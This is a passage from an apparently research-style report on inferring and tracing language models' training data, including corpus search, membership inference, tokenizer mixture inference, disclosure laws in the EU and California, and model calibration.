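pₜ(x, y) = p(x) · π(y | x; θₜ)

where π is the probability that the current model writes answer y. Every update changes π, and so changes the text that the model trains on next. The mix of prompts depends on the model too, because the team discarded a prompt's answers if all of them got the same score.

The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so answering each of the 105,000 prompts once produces over a billion tokens, and another pass produces different answers. A developer could save all of this text, but it would be a record of the model's behavior during training, not a sample from an outside source. The team continued training the 32-billion-parameter model on the same prompts, from 750 steps to 2,300, and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. A description of the prompts would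 be the same for both versions of the model.

### How corpus search works

Searching a corpus can answer some questions that its mixture weights cannot. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced a set of tools for this. Users can count the documents that contain a phrase, or combine conditions to find, for example, documents that mention both a drug and a side effect. The corpora it covers include The Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models and has 286 billion tokens in 211 million documents.

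Infini-gram, a framework for counting exact phrases of any length, uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the corpus "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

| Place in the list | Text from this position on | Position in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 6 |
| 2 | be or not to be | 2 |
| 3 | not to be | 4 |
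| 4 | or not to be | 3 |
| 5 | to be | 5 |
| 6 | to be or not to be | 1 |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. A search for "to be" finds the first match at place 5 and the last at place 6, so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 5 and 1. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding one end of the matching block in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 43 comparisons.

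*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) built on this method to trace a model's output back to its training text. It finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the corpus, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks those documents with BM25, a standard score for word overlap.

In one documented use, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements that OLMo-2-32B, an earlier model from the same institute, gave in several languages. Each answer had a thought process, an explanation and a decision.

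1. The system marked the stretches of each answer that matched training text.
2. The researchers recorded in which part of the answer each stretch fell.
3. They found 86% of the matching tokens in the thought process, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision.

The decision is probably the shortest part, so its small share is unsurprising. But the overlap was low in every language. The search returned documents that shared phrases with the model's reasoning, but these phrases alone do not explain why the model reached its decision.

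An exact count misses several ways in which a corpus can prepare a model for a question:

- Paraphrase: a search for "aspirin can cause stomach bleeding" does not find "gastric haemorrhage is a known effect of acetylsalicylic acid".
- Translation: the model may have learned the fact from a page in another language.
- Composition: one document may say where a writer was born and another which river runs through that town. The model may combine them, although no document names the river of the writer's birthplace.

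Counts can also be too high, because a search for a claim can match documents that deny it. For example, a search for "sugar makes children hyperactive" matches the sentence "it is a myth that sugar makes children hyperactive".

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured how much renaming variables in program code weakens exact matching. Suppose the original reads "for item in basket: total += item.price" and the copy uses "x" in place of "item". The longest match is only "in basket: total +=", which many programs might contain. With excerpts of 7 tokens, OLMoTrace still ranked the true source better than a competing method did. With excerpts of more than 15 tokens, it fell behind by 30 to 45 percentage points in mean reciprocal rank, a measure that is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. The experiments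 were preliminary, but the reason is clear, since longer excerpts contain more renamed variables.

*SoftMatcha* (2025) relaxes the requirement for exact matches. But even a perfect search by meaning would not identify the documents that made the model give its answer. Fact tracing tries to find those documents. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts and select the questions it answers correctly only after this training. A tracing method must then find the abstracts responsible for the correct answers.

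### Frequency and accuracy

An imperfect count could still be useful if it predicted errors. Three earlier studies made the case that it does:

- Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, found that models did arithmetic better with numbers that were common in The Pile. In some cases, accuracy differed by more than 70 percentage points between the most and the least frequent tenth.
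- Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to each question. Accuracy rose with the count, and it fell when they retrained a model without those documents.
- Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that combine images and text. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds five points, the next five points take 10,000 examples.

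These are relationships between averages. In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025), a network learned to fill in altered tokens in Wikipedia text. When the researchers grouped tokens by frequency, average accuracy rose with frequency, but accuracy on individual tokens varied widely. Frequency may therefore help predict the error rate on a large group of inputs much better than it predicts an error on a single input.

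A count of how often a subject appears also does not measure whether the documents agree. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments that varied the proportion of true and false text in the training data of tiny models and measured how often the models gave a correct completion a higher probability than a false one. In one set of experiments the false completions were coherent, so each problem had a single false answer, and in the other they were random.

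| True / false text | Coherent errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 47.2% | 79.5% |
| 40 / 60 | 27.8% | not reported |
| 30 / 70 | 14.7% | not reported |
| 20 / 80 | 9.6% | 63.8% (one run) |
| 10 / 90 | not reported | 59.9% |

With coherent errors, the model followed whichever answer was more common, but with random errors, it chose the true answer more often than not even when 90% of the text was false. According to the paper, this should not be read as a preference for truth. If the false 90% divides evenly among 18 answers, each has only 5%, and the true answer, with 10%, is still the most common. To predict the model's answer, a researcher would have to count each competing answer separately.

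Frequency is also correlated with other properties that affect accuracy. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) used 4,081 phrases such as "pick up" to study Olmo 3. Their frequencies ranged from 2 to 104 million, and log frequency correlated with log predictability at 0.34. The analysis included both in one regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant, which works well when the correlation is this low.

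Word frequency can even account for results that seem to reflect a model's understanding. Researchers sometimes use surprisal, a model's loss on a word, to estimate how novel a metaphor is. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) followed the smallest Pythia model through early training. The correlation between surprisal and novelty scores peaked at 0.62 after 268 million tokens and fell to 0.46 by 15 billion. The word's rarity in Pythia's own training data correlated more strongly with novelty throughout, at about 0.63.

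Controlled pretraining can separate such effects more cleanly than a search of existing data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) mixed natural text with 0.1% synthetic text. Each part had either a few very common items and many rare ones, or an even distribution. At every checkpoint, the researchers tested how well frequency, position and value, alone and in combination, predicted which of two entities the model would choose.

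The developers of Olmo 3 found complete benchmark test sets in their candidate midtraining data, so they trained one model with the matching text and one without it. Removing the text substantially lowered scores on some tests, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. But all the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had also leaked, and the model trained without them did better on that test. The developers of Marin, another open model, attributed a similar result to a difference in format between the leaked questions and the test. So finding the exact question in the corpus did not reliably predict a correct answer.

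### Measuring distance from known pretraining data

Distance from the pretraining data is easier to compute for satellite images, because the datasets are smaller and each image has a location. In *SHRUG-FM*, Cohrs, Osika and colleagues (2025) used models pretrained on SSL4EO-S12, a public dataset of images from about 250,000 places around the world. They kept the pretrained model fixed and trained a second network to mark burn scars, the areas burned by wildfires. The burn-scar dataset has 804 images from the United States.

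To measure familiarity, they sorted the pretraining images into 15 clusters, once by their raw values and once by the pretrained model's features. For a new image, they computed the distance to the nearest cluster centre and a second score, the nearest centroid distance deficit:

NCDD = (sum of the distances to the other 14 centres) − 14 × (distance to the nearest centre)

With three clusters, the factor would be 2. An image at distances 1, 5 and 6 from the clusters scores 11 − 2 = 9. An image at distances 5, 5 and 6 scores only 11 − 10 = 1, because it does not clearly belong to any cluster. But an image at distances 21, 25 and 26 also scores 51 − 42 = 9. A high NCDD therefore shows that one cluster is clearly nearer than the others, but the image may still be far from all of them, so there is reason to compute the plain distance too.

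Cohrs and colleagues grouped the images by landscape features and found a linear relationship between a group's average NCDD and its average F1, a measure of how well the predicted burn scars match the true ones. In a figure caption, they treat high NCDD as the sign of an unfamiliar image. But by the formula, low NCDD should be the sign, and they use it that way when comparing rejection rules. The table gives the F1 on the images that remain after each rule rejects half.

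| Images rejected first | F1 on the rest |
|---|---|
| Far from the nearest centre, raw values | 0.565 |
| Far from the nearest centre, features | 0.603 |
| Low NCDD, features | 0.718 |
| High disagreement between second networks | 0.741 |
| Low elevation | 0.742 |
| Little pasture | 0.755 |

NCDD in feature space clearly beat plain distance, so the pretraining data supplied a useful signal. But a map of elevation or pasture did at least as well without using those data. The comparison probably favours the maps, because the team had selected these landscape features on the same task. The model did badly on a group of images from the southeastern United States, where SSL4EO-S12 has few images. Missing pretraining data could explain this, but the region is also low-lying with large rivers, which may make burn scars harder to recognise. Cohrs and colleagues have not yet tested the first explanation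 by adding images from the region and pretraining again.

The choice of features matters even when the training set is fully known. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) took classifiers trained only on ImageNet and accepted a prediction if enough training images lay close to the new image. They scored the method from 0 (no gain in accuracy over accepting every prediction) to 1 (the largest possible gain). With the same classifier and test images, the method scored 0.45 using features from a DINOv2 model and 0.19 using features from MobileNet-V2, a smaller network.

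The same method would be possible in principle for Olmo 3. Its pretraining mixture has 3.87 billion documents, about 3,000 times as many as ImageNet has training images. Storing one vector of 768 numbers for each document, at 2 bytes per number, would take about 6 terabytes. But a single vector mostly captures a document's topic, so a page that asserts a claim may have nearly the same vector as a page that denies it.

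## Inferring a training corpus that is not disclosed

Anyone can download Olmo 3's training documents and compare a new input with them. Companies don't release the training documents for the leading commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies do publish and on what they can infer from a model's tokenizer, the probabilities it assigns to text, and its answers.

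### What the companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Twelve indicators on data acquisition cover where the data came from, including which five public datasets supplied the most and whether the company trains on its users' data. Five on data properties cover the size of the data, the mix of languages, the mix of domains, access for outsiders, and whether an outsider could reproduce the dataset from the description. The table gives the share of these indicators that each company satisfied.

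| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI, Mistral and Midjourney | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models' weights but disclosed nothing about their training data except its size. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other companies. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reports results on.

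The average transparency score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the indicators were new and Wan and colleagues made others stricter. A clearer sign is that 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2025 scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

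### Proportions from a tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a model reads. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text before pretraining begins:

1. Split the sample into single bytes, which in plain English are single characters.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new token throughout the sample, and add the merge to a list.
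4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary is large enough.

Many developers release the ordered list of merges with the tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) introduced a way to infer the composition of the tokenizer's training sample from that order. Suppose a share α of the sample is English and the rest is program code. To estimate α, an investigator counts some token pairs in public English text and public code.

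| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| "th" | 20 | 4 |
| Two spaces | 1 | 30 |
| "in" | 18 | 6 |

If "th" is the first merge on the list, it must have been at least as frequent in the sample as two spaces:

20α + 4(1 − α) ≥ α + 30(1 − α), so α ≥ 0.578.

If two spaces are the second merge, they must have been at least as frequent as "in":

α + 30(1 − α) ≥ 18α + 6(1 − α), so α ≤ 0.585.

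Two merges have already narrowed the share of English to between 57.8% and 58.5%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, so the investigator can estimate the shares of many languages and kinds of text at once. Let αᵢ be the share of category i, let mₜ be the pair merged at step t, and let cᵢ,ₜ(q) be the frequency of pair q in public text of category i after the earlier merges. Every step then gives

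Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ,ₜ(mₜ) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ,ₜ(q), for every other pair q.

The inequalities are linear in the shares, so linear programming can find the shares that fit them best. The public text never matches the developer's sample exactly, so the program allows small violations and minimises their total.

The method in *Data Mixture Inference* recovered the proportions of human languages, programming languages and data sources with high precision in controlled tests on known mixtures. The paper also estimates the proportions for several released tokenizers.

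| Tokenizer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% of the text is in languages other than English |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% of the text is in languages other than English |
| Llama 3 | GPT-3.5's tokenizer, extended mainly for other languages (48%) |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude | About 60% of the text is code |

These estimates describe the tokenizer's training sample, and a developer can choose a different mixture for pretraining. For example, it may include extra code in the sample so that the tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens. We therefore can't infer the share of code in Claude's pretraining from the 60% figure. Part of the merge list in Llama 3's tokenizer reflects text that OpenAI chose, because Meta reused that part from OpenAI. We also can't use a tokenizer to detect changes in the mixture during midtraining or post-training.

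The estimates could give a user some warning about whole categories of input. If Amharic is almost missing from the tokenizer's sample, the developer probably gave it little weight in pretraining too, and answers in Amharic deserve extra caution. But the user could learn more by testing the model on Amharic questions with known answers. The estimated shares also don't help distinguish a common English question from an obscure one, since both fall in the same category.

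### Testing for a single text

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the simplest test. Models often overfit their training data, which lowers their loss on those examples, so an investigator computes the loss L(x) on a text x and classifies x as a member if the loss is below a threshold.

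The weakness of this test is that some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. A likelihood-ratio test corrects for this by asking how surprising the loss would be in each case:

Λ(x) = p(L(x) | trained with x) / p(L(x) | trained without x)

To estimate the two probabilities, the investigator trains many reference models on similar data, some with x and some without, and records their losses on x. Suppose the losses follow a bell curve centered on 2.90 for models trained with x and 3.00 for models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the model under investigation has a loss of 2.85 on x, the ratio is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125) = 2.72. If a tenth of all candidate texts were in the corpus, this ratio raises the probability that x was in it from 10% to 23%.

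*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) evaluates existing tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on The Pile. In most settings, the tests barely did better than guessing. Duan and colleagues attribute this partly to training on a very large corpus for only a few passes, which leaves little trace of any one text. They also note that a text outside the corpus may closely resemble one inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

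Earlier studies had reported better results, but Duan and colleagues traced some of that success to differences in date between members and non-members. An experimenter might take Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff as members and articles from after it as non-members. The model may then have a higher loss on the newer articles because they mention new names and events. A program that looked for recent years in the text could do well on this test without using the model at all. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, likewise attribute most apparent successes to badly designed experiments in which other features distinguished members from non-members.

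A score that separates old articles from new ones is weak evidence of whether a text was in the training corpus. It is still useful for studying unfamiliar inputs, because it responds to whether a text was written after the data cutoff.

Stronger tests help a little. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied LiRA, a leading likelihood-ratio test, to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The test beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. If the losses with and without a text follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, which is smaller than the gap in the example above.

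Running this test on a commercial model would take a very large amount of computation. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, training a reference model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A reference model on the scale of the 70-billion-parameter example would take almost 5,000 times as many, and the test needs many reference models. The investigator also needs training data similar to the hidden corpus. The survey calls it unrealistic in many cases to assume that an attacker knows the distribution of the training data, and here the investigator is trying to infer that distribution.

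Limited access to the model is another obstacle. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that all earlier tests on language models known to its authors required at least the prediction probabilities, so those tests can't be used on a service that returns only text. The paper develops tests that need only the generated text, but these check whether an example was in the model's prompt, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

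Even a perfect membership test would be a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. Like an exact search of an open corpus, it would return "not a member" for nearly every new question, including those the model answers well. Membership also does not guarantee a correct answer, as the leaked mathematics questions in Olmo 3's candidate data showed. The blurred boundary between members and non-members, which was a problem for Duan and colleagues, may even benefit a user, since a model has had some chance to learn about a text that resembles its training examples.

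### Pooling evidence over many texts

Dataset inference combines weak evidence about single texts to test whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. Puerto and colleagues adapted it by combining paragraph scores into a score for a document or a collection of documents. They argue that membership inference works on large language models only when the investigator has several documents to test.

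The gain comes from averaging. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members differ by only 0.1 standard deviations. The average of n independent scores has the same gap between the two groups, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √n. With bell curves, the AUROC is

Φ(0.1 × √n / √2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Texts in the collection | AUROC |
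|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

Paragraphs from one document share an author and a subject, so they are not independent, and adding more of them helps less than it would if they were.

Averaging over many texts also strengthens false evidence. If the comparison texts are newer than the archive and the model scores them 0.1 standard deviations worse for that reason alone, 1,000 texts will produce equally convincing evidence that the developer trained on the archive, even if it never did. The investigator therefore needs comparison texts of the same kind and date that the developer certainly did not have. A newspaper might use unpublished drafts from the same months.

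A positive result adds one source to a model's known training data. A hospital might learn that a developer trained on a certain medical journal, and so that the model had some chance to learn the journal's subject. The hospital would still not know which articles influenced the model, or whether those articles cover a new question. A negative result is even less informative, because the model could have learned the same facts from other sources.

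### Dating the sources

Developers usually state a single cutoff date for a model, although different sources can stop at different times, as they do in Olmo 3's data. An outsider can try to find such differences by probing the model with text of known date:

1. Choose pages that change over time, such as encyclopaedia articles, and collect the version from each month.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on every version.
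3. Average over many pages and find the month with the lowest perplexity.
4. Repeat the process for news, program documentation and other sources.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, which weakens the simple membership test. Comparing versions of the same page largely avoids this problem, because the versions share most of their wording. But the month with the lowest perplexity is the one the model fits best, and the training data may run well past it. If a 2024 web crawl contains many copies of an article as it stood in 2021, the probe could point to 2021.

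A user without access to probabilities can instead ask questions about dated events, such as who won a monthly competition, and look for the month in which accuracy drops. This method has its own bias, because accuracy may drop before the data end. People keep writing about an event for years, so a corpus contains less text about its last few months than will eventually be written.

Cutoff probing is the most useful of these methods for a system that must decide when to trust an answer, because an operator can use it to identify inputs that are too recent. An assistant whose medical sources seem to stop in early 2025 could run a search for any question about a later drug approval. The method doesn't help with rare questions about older topics. It also needs a date to compare with the cutoff, and many questions whose answers can become outdated, such as who leads a country, don't include one.

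### Disclosure rules in the European Union and California

The law may eventually make some of this guesswork unnecessary. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template requires broad size categories and the web domains that supplied the most content, but not a list of pages.

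In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five public summaries. Those for Apertus, a Swiss open model, and Hugging Face's SmolLM clearly met the legal standard, and Apertus got top marks throughout. Only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. As of March 2026, they had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, which is far less than the template requires. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect these companies were taking advantage of a delay in enforcement, since the Commission's enforcement powers were not due to begin until later in 2026.

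California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its requirements. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, for which ranges are enough;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
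- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, add that it applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. The law sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

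The resulting summaries give little detail. OpenAI's covers its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018. xAI's also lists only broad categories. Such a summary could describe almost any large language model, and a user can't tell from it whether a question is familiar to the model. A searchable list of individual works would help more, but the law doesn't expressly require one.

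xAI sued to block AB 2013 shortly before it took effect. In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for the company while the case continues. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the arguments on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's request and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would leave the constitutional questions open.

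### Reasons for withholding the data

xAI's main argument is commercial. In its complaint, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, the company called its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law asks only for a general description and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

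CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming as secret material it obtained from other people. That objection is weak by itself, because a selection can be valuable even if every item in it is public. The choice of midtraining data made a large difference to Olmo 3's mathematics scores. Exact proportions therefore seem worth protecting from competitors, but it is harder to see what a rival would gain from a list as general as OpenAI's.

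xAI also argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. California treats the summaries as factual information about a product, like other disclosures to consumers, and Judge Bernal thought that view likely to prevail. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in support of transparency, which argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that are becoming part of everyday life. The limits of the state's power are still unclear. At the hearing in November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends.

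Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data, one that Wan and colleagues consider a general disincentive. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that US courts have not conclusively decided whether companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. In a case against Anthropic, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but did not excuse the copies the company had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. Its liability came from where it got the books, which is the kind of fact a detailed list of sources would reveal. Blankvoort and colleagues see copyright as a reason to disclose, because otherwise rights holders can't check whether developers respect their wishes.

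Wan and colleagues doubt that such pressures explain everything, since IBM satisfied every indicator about training data under the same laws. Blankvoort and colleagues similarly argue that rich companies could afford to write adequate summaries, because small open-source teams have done so. Both replies show that disclosure is feasible, but not that it would cost OpenAI or Google as little as it cost IBM, which sells mainly to businesses.

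Most of these objections would not apply if a developer measured how far its training data overlap with its published tests and reported only the result, which would reveal neither the sources nor their proportions. Readers could then judge how much of a test score came from questions the model had already seen. No company satisfied the overlap indicator, which covers this disclosure.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that summaries of a dataset's composition leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind it. For instance, a list of Olmo 3's sources would not show how its developers chose which documents to repeat and which to drop.

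Companies may not know enough about their own training data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spent two years examining leading developers. It found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the ten companies that have changed their data protection practices or agreed to do so.

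## Calibration of a large model's own probabilities

Someone who can't inspect a model's training data or run an ensemble can still use the model's own probabilities. If answers assigned a 90% probability were right 90% of the time, a user could accept those and check the rest. But researchers apply the term "calibration" to at least three different probabilities from a language model.

| Kind | The probability in question | How to obtain it |
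|---|---|---|
| Token calibration | The probability the model assigns to the next token | Read it from the model's output layer |
| Semantic calibration | The share of the model's answers that have the same meaning | Sample many answers to one question and group them |
| Verbal calibration | The number the model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right | Add the request to the prompt |

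Token and semantic calibration are the same on a multiple-choice question, because a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. They differ in free text, where the model divides the probability of one answer among many wordings.

### Early results on multiple-choice questions

An early study, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), found that BERT and the closely related RoBERTa were well calibrated on three language tasks when the test data resembled their fine-tuning data. On data from other sources, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baselines.

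Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They labeled the options with letters and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

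The same team also trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output could partly separate the mathematics and code questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities for both subjects were poorly calibrated.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. On medical licensing questions, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

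OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows that the model's calibration was worse after post-training than before. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that post-training can worsen calibration even while it raises accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found worse calibration in their own post-trained models, though temperature scaling corrected much of it on several tests.

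### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the question to free text. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens but the same answer, so they measure confidence as follows:

1. Put five example questions with answers in the prompt, and sample 50 answers to a new question from the model's unaltered probabilities.
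2. Reduce each answer to a short form and group the ones that mean the same. For answers in full sentences, another language model extracts the short form.
3. Treat the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 samples as the confidence.
4. Over a whole dataset, compare this confidence with how often the largest group is right.

If 35 of the 50 samples mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

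In more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in one word or a full sentence. The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The well-calibrated models included some with fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy. So a small model that gets most questions wrong may still spread its answers widely enough to be calibrated.

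### Why pretraining can produce calibration

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, without reference to the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by asking what a miscalibrated model could gain from a small adjustment.

Suppose that on all questions where a model's largest group has 70% of the probability, that group is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the group by 0.643 and rescaling turns the 70/30 split into 60/40. The average loss on these questions then falls by

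0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats.

A model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on a distribution of questions exactly when no adjustment based only on that confidence can lower the model's loss on that distribution.

The rest of the argument is less certain because it depends on the assumption that pretraining finds any reduction in loss that is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it must start adjusting probabilities at the first token, before the answer exists. If the assumption holds, the model should be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It does not also have to predict which answer is correct.

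To test this, they trained small LoRA adapters on five base models to output the distribution of final answers immediately. Where the adapter did this well, the original model was usually well calibrated. Large errors occurred mostly when the model reasoned step by step.

The same argument could explain why image classifiers vary so much in calibration. The networks that Guo and colleagues studied were overconfident, but Nakkiran and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Minderer and colleagues (2021), as an example of well-calibrated image networks. People often keep training classifiers after the loss on held-out images starts to rise, as long as the number of mistakes keeps falling. Developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises. On this account, the difference in calibration comes from training practice, not from whether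 a network handles images or text.

### What post-training changes

The argument applies only to training with a proper scoring rule, such as the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose that, given everything in the question, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. If the model gives A with probability q, cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

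0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. A model that maximised this reward would always answer A, and its sampled answers would suggest certainty about something it gets wrong 40% of the time.

Experiments mostly support this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the one fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's reasoning became more accurate, but its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance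 in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning left the model overconfident, though it raised accuracy more than fine-tuning on examples did. Fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on out-of-distribution tests.

Benchmarks may encourage developers to accept this tradeoff. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

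### What reasoning changes

Step-by-step reasoning invalidates a different part of the argument, because a model that needs to work through a problem cannot predict its final answer from the question alone. Base models that reasoned this way were badly calibrated on mathematics, where they were underconfident.

This happens because the method's confidence in an answer is the share of sampled solutions that reach it. Suppose a model samples 50 solutions to each of 100 school mathematics problems, and on every problem 30 solutions reach the correct answer while the other 20 make scattered mistakes. The most common answer is then right on all 100 problems, but its confidence is only 60%, so by this measure the model is underconfident by 40 points. For a user who reads a single sampled solution, the confidence is accurate, because that solution has a 60% chance of being correct. Post-trained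 models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on the harder competition problems.

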